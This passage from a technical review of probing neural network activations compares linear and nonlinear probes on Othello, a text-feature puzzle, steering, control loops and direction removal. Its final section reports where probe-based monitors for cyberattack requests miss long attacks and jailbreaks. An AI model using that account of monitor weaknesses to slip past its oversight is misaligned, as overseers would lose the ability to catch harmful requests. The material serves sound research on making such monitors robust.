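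Researchers can also compare models without using board labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, learned linear maps from one model's activations to another's, and report high similarity after alignment. The choice of labels can't affect this comparison, but the method also can't identify the right labels, because two models that both encoded colour in the same exclusive-or would align just as well.

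### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A successful recoding still needs a baseline, because the new labels may simply be easier to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. Let $T$ be the property, $I$ the network's full input, and $O$ a simple description of that input. The floor is the best $R^2$ that anyone could get from $O$, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could get from $I$:

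$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The difference between them is the headroom, and the probe's normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Headroom can disappear because the property hardly depends on anything beyond the simple description, which raises the floor towards the ceiling, or because the input is too noisy to reveal the rest, which lowers the ceiling towards the floor. The paper tests the effect of noise in small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies. When the data became noisier, the share of headroom the probe recovered rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, even though its $R^2$ for a key intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling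 had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the drop in $R^2$ alone would have wrongly suggested a worse representation. A low ceiling limits both linear and nonlinear probes, so a linear probe can score poorly without any gap between the two.

For published language-model probes, the floor comes from fitting several linear and nonlinear models to the wording of the input. The spelling of place names alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places around the world, well below the 0.91 of Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on the largest Llama-2 model. For New York City, spelling gives 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37), and the probe on the same model scored 0.36, which is within that interval. Testing the New York probe for misspecification is therefore of little use until a probe gets a score that the names can't explain.

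For Othello, the simple description includes whether a square has been played on, by which player and how long ago, but leaves out all flips. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. The probes used 1,000 new games, and accuracy replaces $R^2$.

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Headroom recovered, linear | Headroom recovered, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
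| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.745 | 0.892 | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The gap of 0.147 for absolute colour disappears after the recoding. The floors are almost the same, so the new labels aren't easier to guess from the moves.

The table also shows that a floor doesn't protect against misspecification. With the black and white labels, the linear probe scores below the floor, and disc placement explains its accuracy, according to the paper. Adding the activations to a linear probe that already has the placement features barely changes its accuracy (0.767 and 0.768). A researcher with only these labels could easily conclude that the network never computes the flips. But with the relative labels, adding the activations raises accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989.

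The recoding also provides a rare check on the reference model. Knowing whose turn it is lets you convert one set of labels into the other, so the best possible accuracy should be the same for both if the turn can be decoded from the activations. It very probably can, since Li and colleagues' MLP reached about 98% accuracy on absolute colour. The newer nonlinear probe therefore falls about 0.09 short of the best possible accuracy on black and white, probably because it had only about 4,700 training positions per square. If the linear probe's own estimation error is small, its true misspecification is closer to $0.986 - 0.745 = 0.24$ than to the observed gap of 0.147.

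### Structure shared between squares

A change in the probe's form doesn't have to add flexibility. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the 64 separate Othello probes have anything in common. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each of the three labels, and one shared linear map $M$ that turns the activations $h$ into a matrix. It scores label $c$ on square $s$ as

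$$r_s^\top M(h)\, f_c.$$

For any particular square and label, the tensor product probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations. The probe is a restricted version of the ordinary linear probes, so it couldn't have repaired the original misspecification, but it can test whether all squares share one code for mine, yours and empty.

The smaller tensor product probe reached the same 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, while the separate linear probes have 98,304. Three labels require only two directions per square, so the linear probes could be trimmed to 65,536 parameters, which would make the difference much smaller. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also computed the direction that a full-sized tensor product probe uses for each square and label, and found that it almost coincided with the direction of the separately trained linear probe.

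### A feature with no linear code

In the Othello case, the researchers could recode the labels because the game record contained the missing variable. In 2026, BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, set a puzzle whose answer lay in the shape of the activations. A pretrained encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a small five-layer network uses these to detect eight features, such as whether the text is a question or mentions food. The network detects every feature with more than 95% accuracy. Its second layer, which has 64 activations, stores one of the features nonlinearly, and solvers have to find which one and work out how the layer stores it.

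One solver trained a logistic regression and a small MLP on each feature:

| Feature | Linear AUC | MLP AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Question | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Colour | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Food | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Sentiment | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Country | 0.487 | 0.987 |
| Person | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Body part | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Poor training is an unlikely explanation for the gap on the eighth feature, since the same kind of linear probe worked on the same layer for the other seven. The later layers also recover the country label from these 64 activations, so the activations must contain that information.

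The solver first checked whether the "country" label could be computed from two other labels. If it were the exclusive-or of "food" and "person", for instance, the layer wouldn't need to store it separately. The solver compared "country" with the "and", "or" and exclusive-or of all 21 pairs of the other features. The best of these 63 combinations agreed with the country label in 51.2% of cases, which is no better than chance. This check takes seconds, but it covers only variables that someone has labelled. In Othello, the missing variable was whose turn it was, and comparing the colours of different squares wouldn't have revealed it.

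Next, the solver assigned each text to the class with the nearer average activation vector. This was right 49.5% of the time, and the solver took it to mean that the country texts have no single centre. But that doesn't follow. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the two averages, a text is nearer to $\mu_1$ exactly when

$$2(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top x > \lVert\mu_1\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_0\rVert^2,$$

which is a linear rule. The logistic regression had already failed, so this rule was almost certain to fail too. If the country texts formed a ball and the others a shell around it, the two averages would coincide and the rule would be useless, even though the country texts had an obvious centre. A better test of the same idea scores each text by its distance from one class's average.

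The length of the activation vector was more informative, with an AUC of 0.21, or 0.79 with the ranking reversed, so country texts tend to have shorter vectors. Distance from a centre evidently matters, but the modest score suggests that it matters more in some directions than in others.

### Reading the shape from a quadratic fit

A quadratic model can learn which directions matter. The solver reduced the activations to their top eight principal components, added all their squares and pairwise products, and fitted a logistic regression. The AUC rose to 0.973. Two components gave 0.86, and about twelve gave 0.99.

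The fitted squares and products form a symmetric matrix $A$, which a standard calculation breaks down into perpendicular directions $q_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$x^\top A x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2.$$

Each term depends on the squared position of the text along one direction, and the eigenvalue determines how strongly that square raises or lowers the score. The pattern of eigenvalues indicates what kind of nonlinearity the model has found:

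- One dominant eigenvalue means that the property depends on distance along a single direction.
- Several eigenvalues with the same sign and similar sizes mean that it depends on distance from a centre in several directions at once.
- Two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign mean that it depends on a product of two features, because $x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$.

These readings assume that the activations have similar variance along the relevant directions. Otherwise, a large eigenvalue may belong to a direction along which the activations hardly vary. If the model also has a linear weight $v$ along $q_i$, the centre is at $-v/(2\lambda_i)$ instead of zero.

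In the puzzle, the eigenvalue largest in magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the next. The solver then predicted the country label from position along that single eigenvector and got an AUC of 0.944, which is better evidence than the eigenvalue. Because the eigenvalue is negative, the score falls as a text moves away from zero on either side, so texts near zero are the ones that mention a country.

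To identify the direction, the solver compared it with the linear probes for the other seven features. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the food probe, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Its similarity with each of the other probes was at most 0.39 in absolute value. The solver finally dropped the quadratic model and used only the squared projection onto the food direction, which predicted the country label with an AUC of 0.976.

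In simplified form, the texts lie at four points along the food direction:

| Text mentions | Position | Position squared |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 9 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 |
| Food and a country | +1 | 1 |
| Food only | +3 | 9 |

The sign of the position shows whether the text mentions food, and its square shows whether the text mentions a country. No single cut-off separates −1 and +1 from −3 and +3, so a linear probe fails to detect country mentions. The four combinations of food and country were about equally common in the data (365 to 386 texts each), so a correlation between the labels can't explain the shared direction.

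The solver suggests that the network put two features on one direction to save space. That seems unlikely, since the layer has 64 activations and only eight features to store, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on the reason. Adding one squared term to the probe brings it within 0.011 AUC of the MLP, so that term explains nearly all of the gap.

### Days of the week

The numbering of labels can also be wrong. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose a layer arranges them in a perfect circle, with two activations equal to $\cos(2\pi k/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi k/7)$ for day $k$, and a researcher numbers the days from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. The best linear probe has an $R^2$ of only 0.66. It predicts 3 for Monday and 5 for Sunday, because those days are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering.

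A nonlinear reference could reach an $R^2$ of 1. The gap of 0.34 would be real, but it would come entirely from how the days are numbered. If the researcher predicts the sine and cosine instead, the linear probe predicts them perfectly. Treating the days as seven categories also works. For the odd and even months discussed earlier, the researcher can similarly predict the month linearly and then look up whether its number is odd.

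### An order for the diagnosis

The cases above suggest the following order, which starts with the hypotheses that are cheapest to test:

1. Refit the linear probe with a better penalty and, if possible, more data. Check that the reference beats a floor based on simple input features.
2. Split the cases by variables that come with the data, such as position in the sequence, whose turn it is or the sentence template, and fit a linear probe to each group. If the separate probes work but have different directions, the label probably mixes the stored feature with the variable that defines the groups.
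3. Compare the label with Boolean combinations of all other available labels.
4. If the label is a number or a cycle, try other codings, such as separate categories or a sine and cosine.
5. Score the cases by the length of their activation vectors and by distance from each class's average.
6. Fit a quadratic model to a few principal components, look at its eigenvalues, and test the leading directions one at a time. Compare those directions with linear probes for other features.
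7. If most of the gap remains, look for structure that a quadratic model can't express. Some gaps will stay unexplained.

After each promising step, the researcher should build the repaired probe and compare it with the reference on cases not used in the search. If the repair closes only half the gap, the researcher has found only part of the cause.

Closing the gap also doesn't rule out another encoding of the property in the same layer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this by removing each square's linear probe directions from the activations and training a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and the paper concludes that the board representation is unique. That score is surprisingly low, since always answering "empty" should get about 46% unless the paper weighted the three labels equally. Training an MLP on the remaining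 activations would be a stronger test, because a nonlinear copy could survive the removal.

In the same-country case, the second step would probably be enough. Among sentences whose first person is French, the two people share a country only if the second is also French, which a linear probe can detect if the layer stores each person's country linearly. With 50 equally common countries, each group would have only about 80 of the 4,000 sentences, so the researcher would need to collect more sentences for a few countries. If the separate probes work, the researcher can replace the original label with two labels, one for each person's country, and fit a linear probe to each. Testing whether the two predictions match should then give an AUC close to the reference model's 0.97.

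## Whether the gap predicts success in steering and monitoring

Finding the missing term gives a researcher a probe that predicts well, but researchers often want to use a probe for steering (adding its direction to the activations to change the network's output) or monitoring (running it on live inputs to catch harmful requests). The performance gap measures only prediction, so it may or may not indicate how well a probe will work for either use.

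### Forecasting where steering works

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested whether simple measurements of a layer can forecast the effect of steering there. It used prompts with a one-token answer $t$ and computed two accuracies at each layer $\ell$:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \text{share of prompts with } \arg\max_v\,[W_U N(h_\ell)]_v = t,$$

$$A_{\text{mlp}}(\ell) = \text{the same share after replacing } h_\ell \text{ with } h_\ell + f(h_\ell).$$

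Here $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, $N$ is the normalisation step before it, and $f$ is a small neural network trained on 80% of the prompts. The probe gap is $\Delta(\ell) = A_{\text{mlp}}(\ell) - A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)$.

To steer towards an answer, the study took the average activations for prompts with that answer, subtracted the average for the other prompts, and added the difference to the activations on those other prompts. The steering effect is the rise in the probability of the target answer. The study built 25 families of prompts. Each family had two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with about the same number of prompts for each answer and the same templates throughout. These controls mattered because a comparison across less uniform tasks had given a correlation of only 0.18.

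Across the controlled families, each family's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its strongest steering effect, depending on the language model. Part of this correlation comes from families where both values are near zero. Among the 9 to 14 families with an $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 for two of the five models and 0.84 to 0.93 for the other three.

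These correlations are for $A_{\text{lin}}$, and the study reports none for the gap. For arithmetic prompts on Google's Gemma-2-2B model, $A_{\text{mlp}}$ stays between 0.85 and 0.90 from layer 18 onwards while $A_{\text{lin}}$ climbs from 0 to a peak of 0.69. The gap in these layers is roughly $0.88 - A_{\text{lin}}$, so it would predict steering about as well as $A_{\text{lin}}$ does, with the sign reversed, but would add almost no information. Across the five original tasks, the rank correlation between the gap and the best steering effect, calculated from the published numbers, is −0.4, but five points are too few to distinguish this from zero.

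A learned linear correction might close much of this gap. The study tried one, called a "tuned lens", which also adds a constant at each layer. It raised accuracy on geography prompts at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698. The MLP readout's accuracy can't exceed 1, so the correction closed at least 59% of the gap at that layer.

However, the tuned lens was worse for choosing which layer to steer, even though it was the better linear readout. Choosing the layer with the highest uncorrected $A_{\text{lin}}$ gave at least 99.7% of the best available effect in four of the five tasks, but almost none for geography. With the tuned lens, geography reached 100%, but the other four tasks ranged from −2% to 88%. If we ignore normalisation and the layers in between, adding a vector $d$ changes the output scores by roughly $W_U d$. Steering therefore works when $d$ already points towards the target token in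 the output matrix, and accuracy measured with a learned correction doesn't show whether it does.

A trained probe was also a poor guide to which layer to steer. Logistic regression scored above 93% at every layer, which would leave an MLP less than 7 points to gain anywhere. For sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The study's conclusion that a linear separator exists at every layer may not follow from the 93% accuracy. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, so if the probe separated target from non-target prompts, always answering "no" would have scored 97.7%. Balanced accuracy or AUC would show whether the probe separates the two classes.

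### A known interaction in a control loop

Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, provides more direct evidence that correcting a misspecification can improve an intervention. The experiment used small two-block transformers trained to compute

$$y = 0.35x_1 + 0.25x_2 + \gamma x_1x_2 + \varepsilon$$

from sequences with two binary features. A controller then tried to move the value of $y$ to a target over 15 steps. At each step, an estimator read the current value from the activations after the first block, and the controller moved those activations along a fixed direction by an amount proportional to the estimated error. One estimator and its matching direction used $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, while the other pair also used their product.

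Erramilli trained 12 networks with a strong interaction ($\gamma = 1.15$) and 12 with none. The table gives the squared tracking error accumulated over the whole run.

| Target | Without the product | With the product | Reduction (95% interval) | Networks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 1.15$ | 2.632 | 1.870 | 0.762 (0.424 to 1.101) | 11 of 12 |
| $\gamma = 0$ | 1.693 | 1.662 | 0.031 (−0.021 to 0.103) | 6 of 12 |

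The product term cut the error by 29.0% when the target contained an interaction and gave no reliable gain when it didn't. The interval for $\gamma = 0$ allows a gain of at most about 6%. The design is sound because it has both a positive and a negative control. If the product term had helped only by making the estimator more flexible, it should have helped in both conditions.

A simplified calculation shows why a missing interaction harms control. Suppose both features are coded 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common. With $\gamma = 1.15$, switching on $x_1$ raises $y$ by 0.35 if $x_2$ is 0 and by 1.50 if $x_2$ is 1. The best linear predictor predicts a rise of 0.925 in both cases, so the real response is 62% weaker than predicted when $x_2$ is 0 and 62% stronger when $x_2$ is 1.

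For a linear system, Erramilli derives a formula for the true error after $T$ steps, which can be rearranged as

$$e_T = \big[(1+\rho)\,p^T - \rho\big]\,\hat e_0 - m_0, \qquad p = 1 - Kg.$$

Here $\hat e_0$ is the estimated starting error, $m_0$ is the true starting value minus the estimated one, and $\rho$ is the relative difference between the real and predicted responses. $K$ is the controller's strength, and $g$ is the response the estimator predicts from an edit of unit size. With $K = 0.35$ and $g = 0.85$, two settings from the experiment, $p^{15}$ is 0.005, so the estimated error nearly disappears. If the real response is 20% weaker than predicted, a fifth of the true error remains and the controller has stopped correcting it. The formula is exact only for linear systems, but its predictions correlated at 0.952 with the final errors in the transformers.

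The formula also implies that some misspecification is harmless for control. An estimator only has to be right at the starting point and along the directions in which the controller can move. Errors in other directions don't affect the result, but they would still add to a performance gap.

Adding the product changed both the estimator and the edit direction, so the 29.0% improvement can only be attributed to the two together. Erramilli tried to separate their effects by combining each estimator with the other's direction, but the mismatched pairs were unstable in 10 of the 12 networks with an interaction and also failed checks on the size of the edits. Such swaps can be unstable. If an estimator predicts a negative response along the borrowed direction, $p$ is greater than 1 and every correction increases the estimated error.

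Erramilli also supplied the correct product from the start, whereas a researcher who has found only a gap would first have to identify the missing term. Control in a large language model may also be much harder.

### Accurate probes on inert directions

A direction is causally inert if changing the activations along it leaves the network's output almost unchanged. The near-perfect probe that Emneby and colleagues fitted to a small transformer, described earlier, relied on such directions. They trace the problem to least squares without a penalty, because a probe's weight on a principal component $v$ of the activations is

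$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(v^\top h,\; y)}{\mathrm{var}(v^\top h) + \lambda/n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty and $n$ is the number of cases. When $\lambda$ is zero, a component with a tiny variance can get a huge weight.

For example, suppose there are 8,000 cases and the label has variance 1. One component has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3 with the label. Another has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relation to the label, but sampling noise typically gives it a correlation of about 0.011. Without a penalty, the useful component gets a weight of 0.15 and the useless one gets 1.12. With a penalty of $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the weights are 0.11 and 0.0001.

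To test a direction in Llama-2, Emneby and colleagues took two people with different birth years and replaced one person's activation along the direction with the other's:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

If the model uses this direction for birth year, its predicted decade should move towards the second person's. In the small transformer, the edit instead moved the activations so that the probe's prediction changed by a chosen amount. The intervention loss is the squared difference between the output after the edit and the output the edit should have produced. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction directly on intervention outcomes, provided a comparison.

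| Network | Direction from | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 90° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 29° |
| | Intervention training | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| | Intervention training | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

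The prediction losses are for the data used in fitting. Llama-2 has a loss of 13.7 with no edit. Even the best direction only halves this loss, so it gives only partial control over the predicted decade. Emneby and colleagues also searched the span of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights for a combination of inert directions that had an effect, and found none.

For Llama-2, the problem is visible in ordinary held-out data, where the least-squares probe's loss was well above the ridge probe's. But in the small transformer, the inert probe had a held-out loss of 0.0004, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe that steers well, so a researcher who chose the probe with the lower loss would choose the inert one.

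The swap itself exposes the error in both networks. Emneby and colleagues also recommend choosing the ridge penalty by intervention loss. They chose it on the same data they used for the reported results, but they compared only about a dozen penalties, so reusing the data is unlikely to explain such large differences.

### What removing one direction does not establish

Researchers also test whether a network uses a property by removing the probe's direction $\hat w$, scaled to unit length:

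$$h' = h - (\hat w^\top h)\,\hat w.$$

If performance drops after an edit meant to remove a property from a layer, researchers conclude that the network depends on the property, and if performance doesn't drop, they conclude that the network can do without it. Both conclusions assume that the edit removed the property from the layer.

A probe can have a gap of zero even if removing its direction leaves the label readable. Suppose a layer holds two copies of a label, $h = (y, y)$. A probe that reads only the first activation predicts the label perfectly, but removing its direction leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read the label. A probe that averages the two activations makes the same predictions, but removing its direction leaves $(0, 0)$. The gap to a nonlinear reference would be zero for both probes, and no comparison of predictions can distinguish them.

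*Refit the Probe* checked the assumption by training a new linear probe after each removal. It tested five kinds of four-layer sequence model on three tasks (parity, combining permutations and tracking the depth of nested brackets), with four training runs for each combination of model and task. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy. For a transformer on the bracket task, removing the direction reduced the network's accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe still scored 1.000. For parity and permutations, removal reduced the networks' accuracy by less than 5%, which a researcher could have mistaken for proof that the networks didn't use the property.

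A stronger test is iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Removing many directions can damage a network whatever they encode, so the study also removed random sets of the same size for comparison. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task for parity and permutations, removing the probe directions eliminated 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the random sets eliminated at most 4%. For brackets, removing 100 random directions out of 128 was already destructive, so the cleaner comparison is at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% with the probe directions removed and 4% with random ones removed.

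The procedure often removed the maximum number of directions allowed before the probes fell to chance. Probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 parity and bracket runs on larger pretrained models. When they did not, a large drop in performance is still informative, but a small one could mean that the removal was incomplete.

A nonlinear reference is useful after such a removal. In one parity run on a Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer), linear probes fell to 0.514 after 23 removals, but the network still solved the task. The property might have survived in a nonlinear form. A usable linear rule might also have remained without the new probes finding it, since this was the network's last layer and output layers are usually linear. Training a nonlinear reference and a better-tuned linear probe on the remaining activations would help distinguish these explanations.

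Linear removal would fail on the same-country property. A linear probe for it is at chance from the start, so iterative projection would stop without removing anything. Each person's country would remain in the activations, so the unchanged performance would not show whether the model uses that information.

### Errors that a probe detects but an edit does not correct

A probe can detect a model's mistakes without giving a researcher any way to fix them. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied this with Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. Liu had the model answer each training question ten times and looked for "overthinking", meaning a wrong answer to a question that the model got right at least six times.

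A linear probe on the activations at the last token of a wrong answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. The abstract reports this as balanced accuracy, but the balanced figure in the results is 62.3%, and always choosing the more common class would score 66.7%. The probe's AUC of 0.672 indicates a real but modest signal. Nonlinear probes hardly improved on linear ones. An MLP did slightly worse than the linear probe at classifying errors, and a kernel model raised the AUC for predicting whether an answer was correct from 0.720 to 0.734.

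Despite the small gap, none of the 29 linear steering settings that Liu tried on 1,273 test questions reliably improved accuracy. The settings varied the vector, the layer and the strength. Steering tailored to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4), and adding the general direction that separates correct from incorrect answers reduced it by 12.1 points. In three conditions that Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers but corrected no more answers than it made wrong.

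A learned nonlinear edit did better. Liu trained a small network to move the activations of overthinking answers towards the average for correct answers, and accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%. The edit corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct answers wrong ($p = 0.025$). The nonlinear edit seemed to have an advantage even though the gap in prediction was near zero, so a researcher who used the predictive comparison to choose the type of edit would have missed it.

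The evidence for this advantage is weak. The nonlinear edit gained 3.0 points more than the tailored linear one, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points if the two comparisons are independent. The edits also differ in more than linearity, because the linear methods mostly added a fixed vector while the network computed a different change for each activation vector. A learned linear map $h' = Ah + b$ can also change each vector differently, so training one the same way would show how much of the gain requires nonlinearity.

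Timing may explain part of the failure. The probe reads the activations after the model has finished its answer, while steering has to change the answer as the model writes it. At the end of the question, before any reasoning, the probe's balanced accuracy was only 54.4%, so the reasoning that follows probably creates much of the signal the probe detects.

Liu also computes a "probe gap" of 0.23, the difference between accuracies of 81.5% and 58.6%. Both accuracies come from linear readouts, so this gap does not indicate whether the encoding is nonlinear.

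To expose the mistake of treating a detectable error as a correctable one, a researcher has to apply the edit to new questions and count both corrections and damages. The test also needs a case where steering should work. Liu used the same code to steer the model towards refusing borderline requests, and refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50. This shows that the code can change the model's behaviour, but refusing a request is much simpler than repairing a chain of medical reasoning. (The reverse also occurs, and Nadaf's study of short tasks found steering that worked where decoding failed.)

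### Monitoring when the inputs change

A monitor only has to predict, so the performance gap is more relevant to monitoring than to steering. But a deployed monitor receives inputs that differ from its training data. Liu's probe for correct answers had an AUC of 0.716 on held-out answers of the kind used in training, but 0.610 on the test questions, which the model also answered with less randomness. That drop of 0.106 is more than seven times the kernel model's gain of 0.014, so the change in inputs mattered much more than the choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe.

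Kramár and colleagues report error rates for several probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them on short inputs and set the cut-offs on short inputs too. Here are the results for two linear probes and for an attention probe, which passes each token's activations through an MLP and learns how much weight to give each token:

| Probe | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed jailbreaks |
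|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Attention with an MLP | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| The same, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% |

The false alarms are for ordinary traffic, and the jailbreaks are known tricks for disguising a harmful request, applied to short attacks.

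On short attacks, the attention probe misses 3.7 points fewer than the linear probe that averages over tokens. The difference grows to 11 points on long attacks, where both probes are nearly useless, and to 68 points on jailbreaks. The other linear probe uses the same kind of per-token score as the first and differs only in how it combines the scores, yet it catches nearly all long attacks and misses only 3.0% of jailbreaks, close to the attention probe's 2.4%. The 68-point difference is therefore not good evidence that nonlinear probes are far more robust to jailbreaks.

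Averaging fails on long inputs because it dilutes the signal. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores +10 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The attack alone averages +10, but inside 900,000 tokens of code the average is −0.999, far below any cut-off suited to short inputs. Taking the maximum avoids the dilution, but it gives a long benign input more chances to trigger an alarm. If each of 900,000 tokens independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, 59% of such inputs would raise a false alarm. The linear probe with the moving average does raise false alarms more often on long inputs (13.6%) than on short ones (1.0%).

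These error rates therefore don't isolate the effect of nonlinearity. To isolate it, a study would train a linear probe and an MLP that combine tokens in the same way, and test both on short and long inputs. It should also report AUC alongside the error rates, because a probe may still rank long inputs correctly when the old cut-off no longer suits them.

Even a cleanly measured gap need not persist when the inputs change. In the earlier example where the label is $y = h^2$, suppose that a researcher trains three models on values of $h$ between 0 and 1 with plenty of noise-free data, then tests them on values between 1 and 2:

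| Model | $R^2$ between 0 and 1 | $R^2$ between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| Quadratic | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.00 | −2.35 |

On data like the training set, both nonlinear models have a small gap of 0.06 over the linear one. On the new range, the quadratic model beats the linear model by 1.77, while the nearest-neighbour model does worse than it by 1.58 because it predicts about 1 for every new case. The original gap predicts neither result. Performance on the new range depends on whether each model's form still fits beyond the training data, which the researcher can't check without data from that range.

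In the harmful-prompt experiment by Oldfield and colleagues, the neural network's 1.8-point lead on validation data also disappeared on a separate benchmark. A researcher choosing a monitor should therefore label a sample of the inputs it will receive, including long ones, and measure the gap again on that sample with the original cut-offs. If the linear probe does badly, training it on some of the new inputs may help more than switching to a nonlinear model. Adding long inputs to the training data cut the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%.
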